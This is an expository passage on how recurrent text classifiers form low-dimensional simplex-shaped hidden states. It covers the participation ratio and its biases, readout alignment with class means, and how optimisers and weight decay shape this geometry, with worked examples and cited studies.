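In the delayed classification task, changing the optimiser was enough to remove the compression. Farrell and colleagues report that the hidden states formed tight clusters with RMSprop, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradient. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the network solved the same task without forming tight clusters. It used a lazy strategy, in which training leaves the internal representation mostly unchanged and mainly adjusts the output weights. In a rich strategy, training reshapes the hidden states to reflect the task.

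The strength of the initial weights also affects how much training changes the network. Strong random weights already spread the inputs over many dimensions, so a suitable readout can often separate the classes without much change inside the network. Weak initial weights favour a rich strategy, in which the network changes more. In the delayed task, networks with stronger initial weights still compressed their states, but into looser clusters with chaotic activity.

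Farrell and colleagues list three conditions that encourage collapse:

- The loss rewards ever larger outputs, as cross-entropy does, while the hidden units saturate. The states then press against the limits of the units, and differences within a class shrink.
- The training process is highly variable, for example because dropout silences random units.
- Weight decay penalises large weights.

The text classifiers of Aitken and colleagues used cross-entropy loss, saturating units, weight decay and Adam, which rescales steps much as RMSprop does. Their low-dimensional states are therefore what we would expect from this work, even without considering the word statistics. A comparison with plain gradient descent and several initial weight strengths would show how much the simplex depends on these choices.

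Farrell et al. (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn Robust Representations by Dynamically Balancing Compression and Expansion*, found that recurrent networks learn to raise or lower the dimension of their hidden states to match the task, depending on the initial network's dynamics. Farrell (2020), in *Revealing structure in trained neural networks through dimensionality-based methods*, describes a balance between having more dimensions, which makes different objects easier to tell apart, and having fewer, which helps a network treat different examples of the same object alike.

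Suppose two inputs are each 0 or 1, and the class depends on whether they are equal. No straight line separates (0,0) and (1,1) from (0,1) and (1,0), so the network has to bend the plane into a third dimension before a flat boundary can work. Farrell and colleagues report that recurrent networks with low-dimensional inputs first expanded their representations and could then compress them in later steps. The toy language needs no expansion, because flat boundaries on the relative word counts already separate the classes.

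### A bottleneck in gradient descent

Hazelden and colleagues looked for the source of low dimension in the training updates themselves. In *KPFlow* (2025), they divide the effect of one small gradient step on the hidden states into three stages:

δh = -P K P* err

Here err lists how the loss would respond to a small change in the hidden state at each time step of every document. The operator P* carries this information backwards through time. K turns the result into a change in the weights, and then into that change's immediate effect on each state update. P carries those effects forwards through the rest of the sequence.

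The narrow part is K, because all the documents and time steps share the same weights. Suppose that the error asks for a change a_t at a time when the recurrent weights multiply the state h_t. Gradient descent changes the weight matrix by a sum of terms a_t h_tᵀ. At another state h', this produces a direct effect

Σ_t a_t (h_t · h')

up to sign and step size. The correction at h' therefore depends on how similar h' is to the states that the network has already visited. If all those states lie in a few dimensions, a gradient step can distinguish them only through their coordinates in those dimensions. Low-dimensional activity thus tends to produce low-dimensional corrections.

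The main experiments in *KPFlow* used a memory task, in which the network sees a stimulus direction and reports it after a delay. Before training, K had only about four strong modes, which closely reflected the task's inputs. After training, the modes were more complex but still few. P had a much higher effective rank, so *KPFlow* attributes the collapse to K. K started out narrower when the initial weights were weak, but its final effective rank was similar across different initial strengths.

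They conclude from this that collapse results from the structure of the network, not only from the nature of the task. The evidence supports a role for the network, since weight sharing creates the bottleneck. But the inputs determine much of the bottleneck's width, so the experiments don't cleanly separate the effects of the network and the data. The tasks were also simple, and the paper doesn't prove why P has a high rank.

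Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Empirical NTK*, extended the analysis to other architectures, including transformers. They proved that the number of independent modes in K depends on the rank of V, a matrix that collects every vector the weights multiply. In a simple recurrent network, these vectors are the inputs and the previous hidden states. As they widened such a network, the effective rank of the corrections across hidden units kept growing, but the effective rank across time levelled off. The extra units gave the network more directions to move in, but did not let one update distinguish many more patterns over time.

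This bound alone wouldn't predict N-1 dimensions in a text classifier. In the three-class toy language, the four possible words contribute up to four dimensions to V, so V can have rank 6 even if the hidden states already lie in a plane. The bound therefore allows more than the two dimensions that the trained network uses. The result also describes a single update, while the simplex emerges over thousands of updates. Hazelden and colleagues present their mechanism as "complementary to, rather than a general explanation of" low-dimensional dynamics in trained networks.

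### Does the dataset determine the shape?

Aitken and colleagues argue that the structure of the training data determines the dimension and shape of the hidden-state arrangement. They tabulated how often each word appears in each class, then used latent semantic analysis, which finds the main independent patterns in such a table by singular value decomposition. For three-class AG News, two patterns were enough, and the positions of the classes along them matched the arrangement of the trained readout vectors. This is good evidence for their view because the calculation uses only word counts, not a trained network.

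The data can't fully explain the geometry, however. The UGRNN whose states formed a square was trained on the same four-class AG News data as networks that formed tetrahedra. In the delayed classification task, whether clusters formed depended on the optimiser. We can work out from the data which running totals an evidence-counting network needs, but the architecture and training method influence whether it stores only those totals.

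*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* provides the strongest evidence that a task leaves room for other solutions. The method penalises a new network when a linear model can predict its activity from that of previously trained networks, and then repeats the process. On tasks modelled on neuroscience experiments, the resulting networks kept the relevant information in directions that changed over time instead of relying on slow points.

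A text classifier could in principle work the same way. At each step it might store the N-1 relative scores in an (N-1)-dimensional subspace, but rotate that subspace after every word. The final states of equally long documents could still form a regular simplex, but the explored states, collected over all the steps, would spread across many more than N-1 dimensions.

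## What does the participation ratio measure, and when does it mislead?

A network that rotated its stored scores after every word would have low-dimensional final states but high-dimensional explored states. The participation ratio (PR) can reveal this difference, and it lets us compare networks with different numbers of classes. Let C be the covariance matrix of the states, and let λ_1, λ_2 and so on be its eigenvalues, which are the variances along the principal components. Then

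PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i² = tr(C)² / tr(C²)

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. So tr(C) is the total variance of all the units, and tr(C²) is the sum of the squared entries of C. We can therefore compute PR from the second form without finding eigenvalues.

### An effective count of directions

If D eigenvalues equal c and the rest are zero, PR is (Dc)²/(Dc²) = D. In general, PR lies between 1, when all the variance is along one direction, and the rank of C, which is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes PR as a softer count than the rank. Adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by one but hardly changes PR.

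For a balanced regular simplex, PR is exactly N-1. If the N corners lie at distance 1 along N perpendicular axes and the network visits each corner equally often, each coordinate is 1 with probability 1/N and 0 otherwise. Its variance is then 1/N - 1/N², and the covariance between two coordinates is -1/N². Multiplying C by a vector whose entries sum to zero scales the vector by 1/N, while multiplying it by (1,1,...,1) gives zero. So C has N-1 eigenvalues equal to 1/N and one equal to 0, which gives PR = N-1. States that fill the simplex evenly give the same value, because its symmetry makes the variance equal in all N-1 directions.

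PR can also be understood through pairs of states. If x and y are two states drawn independently and measured from the mean, then tr(C) is the average of ‖x‖² and tr(C²) is the average of (x · y)². So when all states are equally far from the mean, 1/PR is the average squared cosine of the angle between two random states. For example, if the states are split equally among the corners of an equilateral triangle, two random states coincide a third of the time, with a squared cosine of 1, and otherwise lie 120 degrees apart, with a squared cosine of 1/4. The average is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, so PR is 2.

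PR is hard to guess from the correlations between individual units. Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba (2025), in *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks*, point out that even very weak correlations can greatly affect PR in a large network, because each unit is paired with so many others. If all 128 units of a toy-language network have the same variance, and c² is the average squared correlation between two of them, then PR = 128/(1 + 127c²). A PR of 9, which we expect for ten classes, requires a typical correlation of only about 0.32.

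### Unequal variances, weak directions and rare classes

The participation ratio can differ a lot from the number of directions a network uses. The table compares it with the variance-threshold dimension for a balanced simplex and three distorted cases.

| States | PR | Components needed for 95% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced regular simplex, 10 corners | 9 | 9 |
| Eigenvalues 10, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.14 | 6 |
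| 2 directions of variance 1, 126 of variance 0.01 | 5.28 | 112 |
| Three regular corners, visited with frequencies 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.71 | 2 |

In the second row, the eigenvalues add up to 15 and their squares to 105, so PR is 225/105, or about 2.14. The states vary in six directions, but one has most of the variance. PR is therefore useful for judging how many directions have comparable variance. It's a poor guide to how many directions matter for the answer, because a readout can use a direction with little variance by giving it large weights. For example, stretching a triangle of states to twice its size along one direction and halving the readout weights along that direction lowers PR from 2 to 1.47 without changing any logit.

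The third row shows the opposite error. Each of the 126 weak directions has a hundredth of the variance of a strong one, but together they account for 39% of the total. PR is 5.3, close to the 5 that a six-class simplex would give, although only two directions stand out. The 95% threshold does far worse, because reaching 95% of the variance takes 110 of the weak directions as well as the two strong ones. A plot of the eigenvalues in descending order would clearly show the gap after the second.

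In the last row, the corners themselves form a perfect equilateral triangle, and only the frequencies differ. If the network visits corner i with probability p_i, the covariance matrix is

C = diag(p) - p pᵀ

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For p = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.24 and 0.10, so PR is 0.34²/(0.24² + 0.10²) = 1.71. One rare class lowers it further than one dominant class does here: frequencies of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 give 1.55. A PR below N-1 can therefore come from an unbalanced test set, and weighting the classes equally removes this effect.

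### Shapes with the same covariance

PR depends only on the covariance matrix, so it can't distinguish shapes that have the same variances. A regular simplex with ten corners, a solid nine-dimensional ball and a nine-dimensional Gaussian cloud all have a PR of 9 if each has equal variance in every direction. The eight corners of a cube and the four corners of a regular tetrahedron both have a PR of 3. We would expect a PR near N-1 from a simplex, but that value doesn't show that the states form one.

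The participation ratio (PR) provides some information that the variance threshold lacks. If the states lie in D dimensions, then PR = D/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the variances along the D principal components, divided by their mean. For a ten-class network whose states lie in nine dimensions, a PR of 8.5 means that v is about 0.24, so the variances are fairly even. They could be much more uneven and still require all nine components to reach 95% of the total variance.

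To identify the shape, we need a measure beyond the covariance, such as how lopsided the cloud is. Along the line from the centre of a triangle through one corner, the three corners sit at 1, -1/2 and -1/2, and their cubes average 0.25. For a ball or a Gaussian cloud, the average cube is zero along every line through the centre, because each side mirrors the other.

We can also compute the PR of the N class means, weighted equally, instead of the PR of all the states. N points span at most N-1 dimensions, so their PR is at most N-1. It reaches that maximum only when the variance is equal in all N-1 dimensions, which requires the points to be equidistant. Four class means at the corners of a square give 2, while a regular tetrahedron gives 3. This version of PR therefore tests whether the classes are arranged regularly, but it still doesn't determine the outline of the cloud. For example,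 if we cut a disc into three equal sectors and treat each as a class, the three means form an equilateral triangle.

PR also treats curved shapes as if they were flat. Points spread evenly around a circle have a PR of 2, although a single number, the angle, locates each one. Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz (2025), in *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks*, warn that PR approximates the states by an ellipsoid and may greatly overestimate the dimension of a strongly curved surface. They also use the Lyapunov dimension, calculated from the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink as the network runs. That measure suits the chaotic random networks they study, but not a text classifier running without input, because it is zero if every disturbance eventually shrinks, however slowly. It would therefore miss the slow directions in which the classifier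 stores evidence.

### Which states to include

The covariance matrix measures variation around the mean, so a standard PR calculation first subtracts each unit's average over all the states. Skipping this step can raise or lower the PR. A simplex with one corner at distance 1 along each of N axes has an uncentred PR of N instead of N-1. If a triangle has variance 1 in each of its two directions and its centre is 10 units from the origin, at right angles to its plane, the uncentred eigenvalues are 100, 1 and 1, which gives a PR of 1.04 instead of 2. Centring should matter little for the toy-language networks of Aitken and colleagues, whose simplexes were roughly centred on the origin.

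Chun and colleagues also distinguish centring that subtracts each unit's average from centring that subtracts each state's average over all units. The two generally give different dimensions. PCA uses the first, which is the right choice for studying how a network arranges its responses to different inputs.

A second choice is whether to pool the states from every step or use only the final ones. The covariance of the pooled states is W + B, where W is the average covariance within a step and B is the covariance of the step means. If every evidence word pushes the state by a constant amount towards its corner and the classes are balanced, the mean stays at the centre, so B is zero, and the variance at each step is equal across the same N-1 directions. Pooling then leaves PR at N-1.

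A drift that all documents share changes this. Suppose the final states of a three-class network have variance 1 in each of two directions. Earlier states are less spread out, so suppose the within-step variance, averaged over all steps, is 0.5 in each direction. If the shared drift adds variance 0.5 in a third direction, the pooled states have a PR of 3. If it adds variance 5, their PR is only 1.41. The final states have a PR of 2 in both cases.

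Amin (2026), in *Structure is in the zoom*, gives the exact condition under which adding B lowers PR:

PR(W)/PR(B) > 1 + 2(1 - a)/β

The ratio β = tr(B)/tr(W) is the variance of the means relative to the variance within groups. The alignment a is zero when the means vary only in directions where the groups have no spread, and it grows as the means line up with the directions of greatest spread. In the drift example, a is 0 and PR(W)/PR(B) is 2. The right-hand side is 5 for the small drift, so that drift raises PR, and 1.4 for the large drift, which lowers PR.

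Amin applied the condition to recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching moving gratings, with the activity grouped by the gratings' direction of movement. In eight recordings, the fluctuations within a group had a PR between 73 and 173, while the group means had a PR between 4 and 6. The means lay along directions of strong fluctuation, so including them lowered the overall PR. In recordings from a second laboratory, the means lay mostly along directions of weak fluctuation, so including them raised it. The same condition applies to final states grouped by class, so a single PR for all final states mixes the arrangement of the classes with the spread within each class.

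Pooling states across steps also reveals a rotating memory. Suppose a three-class network reads ten words and, after each one, stores its two relative scores in a new pair of directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones, with variance proportional to the number of words read. The states at any one step have a PR of 2, but the pooled states have a PR of about 15.7. Aitken and colleagues found over 95% of the variance of the explored states in N-1 dimensions, so their toy-language networks can't have been rotating their memory this way.

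### Too few samples

Researchers calculate PR from a limited number of states, which tends to make it too low. With P states, the estimate of tr(C²) averages over all P² ordered pairs, including the P pairs that match a state with itself. These self-pairs have a squared cosine of 1, but they would be negligibly rare in an unlimited population. If the true PR is 50 and all states are equally long, pairs of different states have an average squared cosine of 1/50, or 0.02. With 200 states, the self-pairs add about 1/200, or 0.005, so the estimated PR is about 1/0.025 = 40.

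Recording only some of a network's units has a similar effect. For P inputs and Q recorded units, Chun and colleagues derive the approximation

1/PR_naive ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR

where PR_naive is the usual estimate and PR is the value for unlimited inputs and units. If the true PR is 50 and P and Q are both 200, the right-hand side is 0.03, so the usual estimate is about 33. Doubling the number of inputs raises it only to about 36, because the limited number of units still holds it down.

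The approximation assumes that the inputs and units are independent random samples, that P, Q and the true PR are large, that all states are similarly far from the mean, and that all units have similar overall activity. Unequal distances from the mean increase the bias. For example, if half of 200 states lie at the mean and the other half are equally far from it, the bias is as large as it is for 100 states that are all equally far from the mean.

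Chun and colleagues remove most of the bias by averaging only over combinations of different inputs and different units. Centring introduces products of up to four states, so the calculation needs at least four inputs. The corrected numerator and denominator are each unbiased, but their ratio is still slightly biased. In simulations with a true dimension of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over wide ranges of P and Q.

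In an artificial network we can record every unit, so the units are not a sample and the 1/Q term is not an error. Each row of the data matrix holds the response to one input, and the appropriate version is the row correction, which leaves out repeated inputs but keeps all pairs of units. Chun and colleagues tested it on the language model Llama 3, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages and all 4,096 units of a layer. As they reduced the number of sentences, the row correction worked as well as the full one, while correcting only for units was no better than the usual estimate.

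For a small simplex the bias is modest. Amin derives a related formula for n independent Gaussian samples with true PR d:

PR(n) = d(n - 1)/(d + n)

For ten classes, d is 9, and the formula gives a participation ratio of 8.85 for 600 final states and 7.47 for 50. With hundreds of documents, limited sampling is therefore unlikely to affect Aitken and colleagues' main result much. It would matter far more for a network with hundreds of classes.

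Pooled states need more care because successive states in a document are not independent. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026) explain in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* that a path provides roughly one independent sample per autocorrelation time, the time over which activity remains similar to itself. In the cortex this is often about 100 milliseconds, so a one-second reaching movement provides only about ten independent samples. When they accounted for such short recordings, a randomly connected network gave a dimension consistent with measurements from primate motor cortex. Low dimension in a short recording is therefore poor evidence of specially organised connections.

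A text classifier that integrates evidence has long autocorrelation times, so a 35-word news item contributes far fewer than 35 independent states. The number of documents is therefore a safer value for P than the number of states. The row correction leaves out only the pairs that match a state with itself, which isn't enough for pooled states. It could be extended to leave out all pairs from the same document.

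### Noise pushes PR up

Random noise has the opposite effect. If it adds the same variance in every direction, it pulls PR towards the total number of units. In a 128-unit network with two directions of variance 1 and no other variation, adding noise of variance 0.1 in every direction raises PR from 2 to about 60, because the noise is spread over so many directions.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured both effects in small transformer language models. Oskin averaged the internal state for each token over a set of contexts, then calculated the PR of these averages. Averaging over a limited number of contexts leaves estimation noise, which raises PR, but limited sampling also makes the eigenvalues look more unequal than they are, which lowers PR. The noise varied by a factor of 700 between training runs of the same model, so it could have distorted comparisons between them.

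To remove the noise, Oskin split the contexts into two halves, averaged each half, and used the covariance between the two sets of averages. Noise in one half is independent of noise in the other, so it contributes nothing to this covariance on average. The correction changed PR by less than one unit in every run, so the noise had little effect here.

A trained recurrent classifier normally produces the same hidden states each time it reads the same document, so its individual states contain no measurement noise. Weak directions in their covariance reflect real activity, even if the classifier doesn't use it. But the class means contain estimation noise, because each is an average over a limited number of documents. The split-half method is therefore well suited to the PR of the N class means.

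### Five kinds of measure compared

Aitken and colleagues compared five measures of dimension on both the hidden states and the slow points of their toy-language networks, for every number of classes from 2 to 10.

- They tried the variance threshold at 90%, at 95% and at a share that grows with the number of classes, N/(N+1).
- The global PR uses the covariance of all the points, as above.
- The local PR picks a random point, finds its k nearest neighbours, calculates the PR of that small group, and averages over several such points.
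- The nearest-neighbour estimate, due to Levina and Bickel, compares the distance to a point's k-th neighbour with the distances to its closer neighbours. In m dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows as r^m, so the ratios between these distances reveal m.
- The correlation dimension comes from the fraction of all pairs of points that are closer together than r. It is the slope of the logarithm of this fraction against the logarithm of r.

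The third version of the variance threshold depends on N because a fixed threshold undercounts dimensions once N is large enough. In an evenly filled simplex, N-2 components hold (N-2)/(N-1) of the variance. This share reaches 95% at N = 21, so a fixed 95% threshold counts 19 dimensions instead of 20. The third version uses N/(N+1), which is always above (N-2)/(N-1), so it counts all N-1 dimensions of an ideal simplex.

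Aitken and colleagues kept the 95% threshold and the global PR because these two measures came closest to N-1. The case for N-1 would be stronger with independent reasons to distrust the other three.

The local PR suffers badly from limited sampling because each neighbourhood contains so few points. With ten neighbours and a true dimension of 9, Amin's formula gives a local PR of 4.5. The correlation dimension needs enough pairs at short distances, and these become scarce as the dimension grows. Halving the distance cutoff r leaves a quarter of the pairs in a plane but only about one in 500 in nine dimensions. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott note in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) that the data required for such estimates grow exponentially with the dimension.

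The toy language may add another problem. Word counts are whole numbers, so documents with the same counts should end close together, with gaps between these groups. A point's nearest neighbours may then mostly share its counts, and measures based on short distances would describe the small differences within a group instead of the simplex the groups form.

Aitken and colleagues also plotted the global PR against N for several strengths of L2 regularisation. In the toy language, the states resembled a regular simplex over a wide range of strengths, wider than for natural text, so the N-1 pattern there doesn't depend on one carefully chosen penalty. In general, though, they found strong regularisation can reduce the dimension and weak regularisation can increase it.

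They plotted test accuracy next to PR, which matters because a network can also become low-dimensional by failing to learn. Oskin gives an example from eight training runs of the same language model. In the five successful runs, the average PR over the first five layers was between 98 and 107. In the three that trained poorly, it was between 30 and 46, and one layer in one of these runs had a PR of 1.1 out of a possible 768.

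## Do the readout vectors point at the vertices of the simplex?

Dimension measures such as the participation ratio describe only the hidden states, but a classifier's answer also depends on its readout vectors. Aitken and colleagues report that each readout vector points at its own class's corner of the simplex. Their measurements clearly show that the readout vectors themselves form a regular simplex. The evidence that it lines up with the hidden-state simplex is less direct, although there are good theoretical reasons to expect this in networks trained with an L2 penalty.

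### Three tests of the readout vectors

Aitken and colleagues measured the readouts of their toy-language networks, trained with an L2 penalty of 0.0005, and found three regularities:

- The readouts of a network had nearly equal lengths.
- The angle between any two readouts was very close to the simplex angle, arccos(-1/(N-1)).
- The subspace percentage Λ was close to 1.

To calculate Λ, take each readout r_i and project it onto the subspace spanned by the other N-1 readouts. If r_i' is this projection, then

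Λ = (1/N) Σ_i ‖r_i'‖ / ‖r_i‖

Λ is 0 if the readout vectors are all perpendicular and 1 if each is a linear combination of the others, so that all N fit into N-1 dimensions.

These tests differ in how well they distinguish a simplex from a random arrangement. In the 128 dimensions of the toy-language GRUs and UGRNNs, random vectors are almost perpendicular, with angles of 90 degrees, give or take about 5.

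| Classes | Simplex angle | Difference from 90° | Λ for a simplex | Λ for random vectors (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120° | 30° | 1 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 109.5° | 19.5° | 1 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 96.4° | 6.4° | 1 | 0.27 |

With three classes, even a single angle of 120 degrees would be very unlikely by chance. With ten classes, the evidence comes from all 45 angles together, because a single angle of 96.4 degrees would be unremarkable. The middle 80% of the angles between random vectors would run from about 83 to 97 degrees, while the angles that Aitken and colleagues measured varied so little that their middle 80% is almost invisible in the plot.

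Λ is much more sensitive when there are many classes. If all the readouts have equal lengths and every pair has the same cosine c, then

Λ² = (N-1)c² / (1 + (N-2)c)

For ten classes, a regular simplex has c = -1/9, which gives Λ = 1. If c were -0.1, the angles would be only 0.6 degrees smaller, but Λ would drop to 0.67. A value near 1 is therefore strong evidence that the readouts have lost their extra dimension, but not that they form a regular simplex. Four readouts pointing at the corners of a square also have Λ = 1, and only the angle test rules them out, because neighbouring readouts meet at 90 degrees and opposite ones at 180.

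Equal lengths are the weakest evidence of the three, because the lengths of random vectors with 128 independent Gaussian entries vary by only about 6%.

### Comparing readouts with hidden states

All three tests compare readouts with one another. Rotating all of a network's readouts together would not change the results, even if the readouts no longer pointed anywhere near the hidden states.

High accuracy rules out some of these rotations but not all. Let v_i be the unit vectors from the centre of the hidden-state simplex to its corners, and let w_i be the corresponding unit vectors for a second regular simplex, orthogonal to every hidden state. Suppose the readouts are r_i = v_i + 3w_i. The second term adds nothing to any logit, so the network classifies exactly as it would with r_i = v_i. The readouts have equal lengths and the pairwise angles of a regular simplex, and Λ is 1. But each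 readout is about 72 degrees from the direction of its corner (cosine 0.32).

A direct test needs a separate cosine for each class,

cos_i = r_i · (μ_i - μ) / (‖r_i‖ ‖μ_i - μ‖)

where μ_i is the mean final state of class i and μ is the average of the class means. For an unrelated readout in 128 dimensions, this would typically be within about 0.09 of zero. In a symmetric cloud, the class mean and the corner lie in the same direction from the centre. In a lopsided cloud they may not, so it matters which of them a researcher uses.

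Aitken and colleagues offer other evidence of alignment. In their plots for three and four classes, the readouts visibly point at the corners. They also report that the readouts lie almost entirely within the N-1 dimensions that contain the hidden states, which rules out the example with w_i. For three classes, these dimensions form a plane, and a regular set of readouts in that plane can differ from the corners only by a rotation or reflection. If documents were spread evenly in all directions from the centre, rotating the readouts by 12 degrees would misclassify a tenth of them, so the readouts of an accurate network must point close to the corners.

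The deflections provide a further check. In the three-class toy language, each evidence word deflected the hidden state along the readout of the class it supports, at every point in the document. A document made only of one class's evidence words therefore ends up displaced along that class's readout. For larger N, where a plot can't show the whole cloud, a table of cosines would be more convincing.

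Some researchers skip this check and use the readouts in place of the class means. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) tracks the spread of cosines between readouts because neural collapse predicts that readouts and class means match. The accuracy of this substitution depends on how closely they match, which in turn depends on how the network was trained.

### How the loss aligns readouts with class means

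The gradient of the cross-entropy loss explains why we should expect alignment. For one document, the gradient with respect to readout i is

(p_i - y_i) h_T

where p_i is the predicted probability of class i, and y_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the earlier news example, the network gave World, Sports and Business probabilities of 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042, and the label was Sports. Gradient descent therefore adds 0.156 h_T to the Sports readout and subtracts 0.114 h_T and 0.042 h_T from the other two, all times the learning rate. These changes add up to zero, as they always do, because the probabilities and the labels both sum to 1.

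Now add an L2 penalty λ‖r_i‖² for each readout and average the loss over D documents. At a stationary point, where the total gradient is zero,

r_i = (1/(2λD)) Σ_d (y_i^d - p_i^d) h_T^d

with d running over the documents. Each readout is a weighted sum of final states. Documents in class i have positive weights and all other documents have negative ones. It follows that the readouts lie in the span of the final states and that they add up to zero. N vectors that add up to zero fit into N-1 dimensions, so Λ must be 1.

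The weights also show where each readout points. When the readouts are very short, the network gives every class a probability of about 1/N. If the classes are balanced, the formula then becomes

r_i ≈ (μ_i - μ) / (2λN)

so each readout points exactly at its class mean, measured from the centre. This holds for any shape of cloud. A strong penalty keeps the network close to this case, and the first step of plain gradient descent from very small readouts has the same direction.

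As the readouts grow, documents the network classifies confidently get weights near zero, and those near the boundaries get most of the weight. In a regular simplex, the documents lie symmetrically around each corner, so the readout still points at the corner, but in a lopsided cloud, the documents near the boundaries can pull a readout away from its class mean. We should therefore expect closer alignment in the toy language than in real news.

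The same loss also pushes the final hidden state of the news example towards the Sports readout and away from the others, along 0.156 r_Sports - 0.114 r_World - 0.042 r_Business. Updates to the recurrent weights can't move every document's final state exactly in the direction the loss pushes it, but the readouts and final states each pull the other towards alignment.

Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) worked out a simple case of this mutual pull in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*. Their network has no tanh or gates and learns to output a slowly fading running total of its input. An input pushes the hidden state along the vector u, which corresponds to a word's deflection, and v is the readout. If both vectors start small, each changes at a rate proportional to the other, so their average grows exponentially while their difference shrinks. If they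 also start perpendicular and equally long, as two random vectors roughly do, their cosine reaches 0.88 by the time their average has doubled and 0.98 by the time it has tripled. The recurrent weights then develop a slow mode in the same direction.

Large initial recurrent weights can instead lead to a lazy strategy, provided that they already include time constants close to the required one.

Readout vectors can align with the class means even if the final states of a class don't gather at a single point. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) proves a theorem about two-layer networks in which the features of each class converge to a common direction but can keep different lengths. If the classes also have equal scales, each readout converges to the direction of its centred class mean. In text classifiers, the final states of a class differ in direction as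 well as length.

### Penalties and optimisers

Without an L2 penalty, plain gradient descent still changes the readouts by amounts that add up to zero, so their sum stays at its initial value. Any part of an initial readout that lies outside the span of the final states also stays unchanged, because the gradients have no component outside that span. If ten readouts have learned simplex components three times as long as the random parts left over from initialization, their typical cosine is -0.1 instead of -0.111. This is the case where Λ is only 0.67. The leftover parts matter less as the learned components grow.

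The penalty removes them gradually. With plain gradient descent and learning rate η, each step multiplies the sum of the readouts by 1 - 2ηλ. If η is 0.1 and λ is 0.0005, the sum takes about 23,000 steps to fall to a tenth of its initial length.

Aitken and colleagues used Adam, which rescales individual steps, so the steps for different classes no longer cancel. An optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient is an extreme case. For a hidden unit with positive activity, the news example would move the Sports weight up by one step and the World and Business weights down by one step each. These steps don't add up to zero, even though the gradients do.

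Whether the formula for r_i holds at convergence depends on how the optimiser applies the penalty. If Adam includes the penalty in the gradient before rescaling, its updates settle only where the whole gradient is zero, so the formula still holds. AdamW, a variant of Adam, shrinks the weights in a separate step. Its updates settle where this shrinkage balances the rescaled gradient, and the readouts generally don't add up to zero there.

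Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, tested this difference in about 3,900 training runs, mostly on image classifiers. They also proved that, for sign-based descent with the features fixed at the corners of a regular simplex, separate shrinkage makes the squared length of the readout sum approach a value proportional to (N-2)²/λ², which is positive for three or more classes. With the penalty inside the gradient instead, the sum first grows and then shrinks, and it can vanish if the learning rate decays suitably.

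In one set of image experiments, a measure of the readout sum fell by over 99% with stochastic gradient descent and by 81% with Adam, but rose far above its initial value with AdamW. A separate comparison used each optimiser's best-aligned run. The AdamW network's class means were closer to a regular simplex than the Adam network's, but the mismatch between its readouts and class means was almost three times as large (0.49 against 0.17). Hidden states can therefore form a good simplex even when the readouts don't match it.

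Part of that mismatch is probably harmless. Adding the same vector to every readout changes all the logits by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Zhao and colleagues also moved gradually from AdamW to Adam while keeping the total weight decay fixed, and the geometry improved with little effect on validation accuracy. For a network trained with AdamW, it makes sense to subtract the average readout before calculating cosines. But the readouts then always sum to zero, so Λ is automatically 1 and no longer tests anything.

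Aitken and colleagues put the penalty in the loss and let the learning rate decay, so their networks belong to the favourable case. For this kind of training, the theory predicts a Λ close to 1, which is what they found. A toy-language network trained with AdamW might well give a lower value with equally good hidden states.

The penalty seems to matter for alignment more generally. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) describes networks that predict numbers instead of classes and so don't use softmax. On one dataset, features and weights lined up when weight decay was 0.001, but not when it was 0.0001, 0.00001 or zero. Unwanted variation in the features shrank even with the weaker penalties. But a penalty may not be necessary, since Zhao and colleagues cite a simplified model in which full neural collapse emerges without one.

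### Aligned and oblique networks

Some recurrent networks solve their tasks with readouts almost perpendicular to their main activity. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2024) call these networks oblique in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*. In an aligned network, the readouts lie along the leading principal components of that activity. The size of the readout weights before training largely determines which type develops.

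Their explanation starts from the output for a single readout vector w and hidden state x:

z = ρ ‖w‖ ‖x‖

where ρ is the cosine between w and x. The task fixes the size of z. In a network of 256 units with typical activities around 1, ‖x‖ is about 16. If ‖w‖ is 1/16, an output of 1 requires ρ to be about 1. If ‖w‖ is 1, ρ has to be about 0.06, which is no more than the typical cosine between two random vectors in 256 dimensions.

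They tested this on a cycling task, in which a brief input pulse determined whether the network's two outputs produced a clockwise or an anticlockwise rotation. In the network with small readout weights, the two leading components of the hidden states reconstructed the output with an R² of 0.99. In the network with large readout weights, the same reconstruction had an R² of 0.005, and it took eight components to get above 0.9.

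The dimension of the hidden states would hardly have revealed this difference, since four components held 90% of the variance in the aligned network and five did in the oblique one. A plot of the two leading components would have been misleading, because the oblique network's states rotated in the same direction there in both conditions, while its outputs rotated in opposite directions. The activity that produced the correct output was in components with little variance.

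Schuessler and colleagues trained all the weights in networks on five tasks and found the same link between readout size and alignment. Small readouts grew somewhat during training but remained much smaller than large ones. Schuessler and colleagues point out that standard software defaults to large initial readout weights, so oblique networks may be common.

Oblique networks also varied more in how they solved the same task. On the cycling task, three aligned networks had nearly identical trajectories apart from a rotation, while the trajectories of three oblique networks visibly differed. Across the five tasks, a rotation-independent measure of dissimilarity was higher for the oblique networks. When the readout depends on small components, the task puts few constraints on the large ones.

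### Noise and stability

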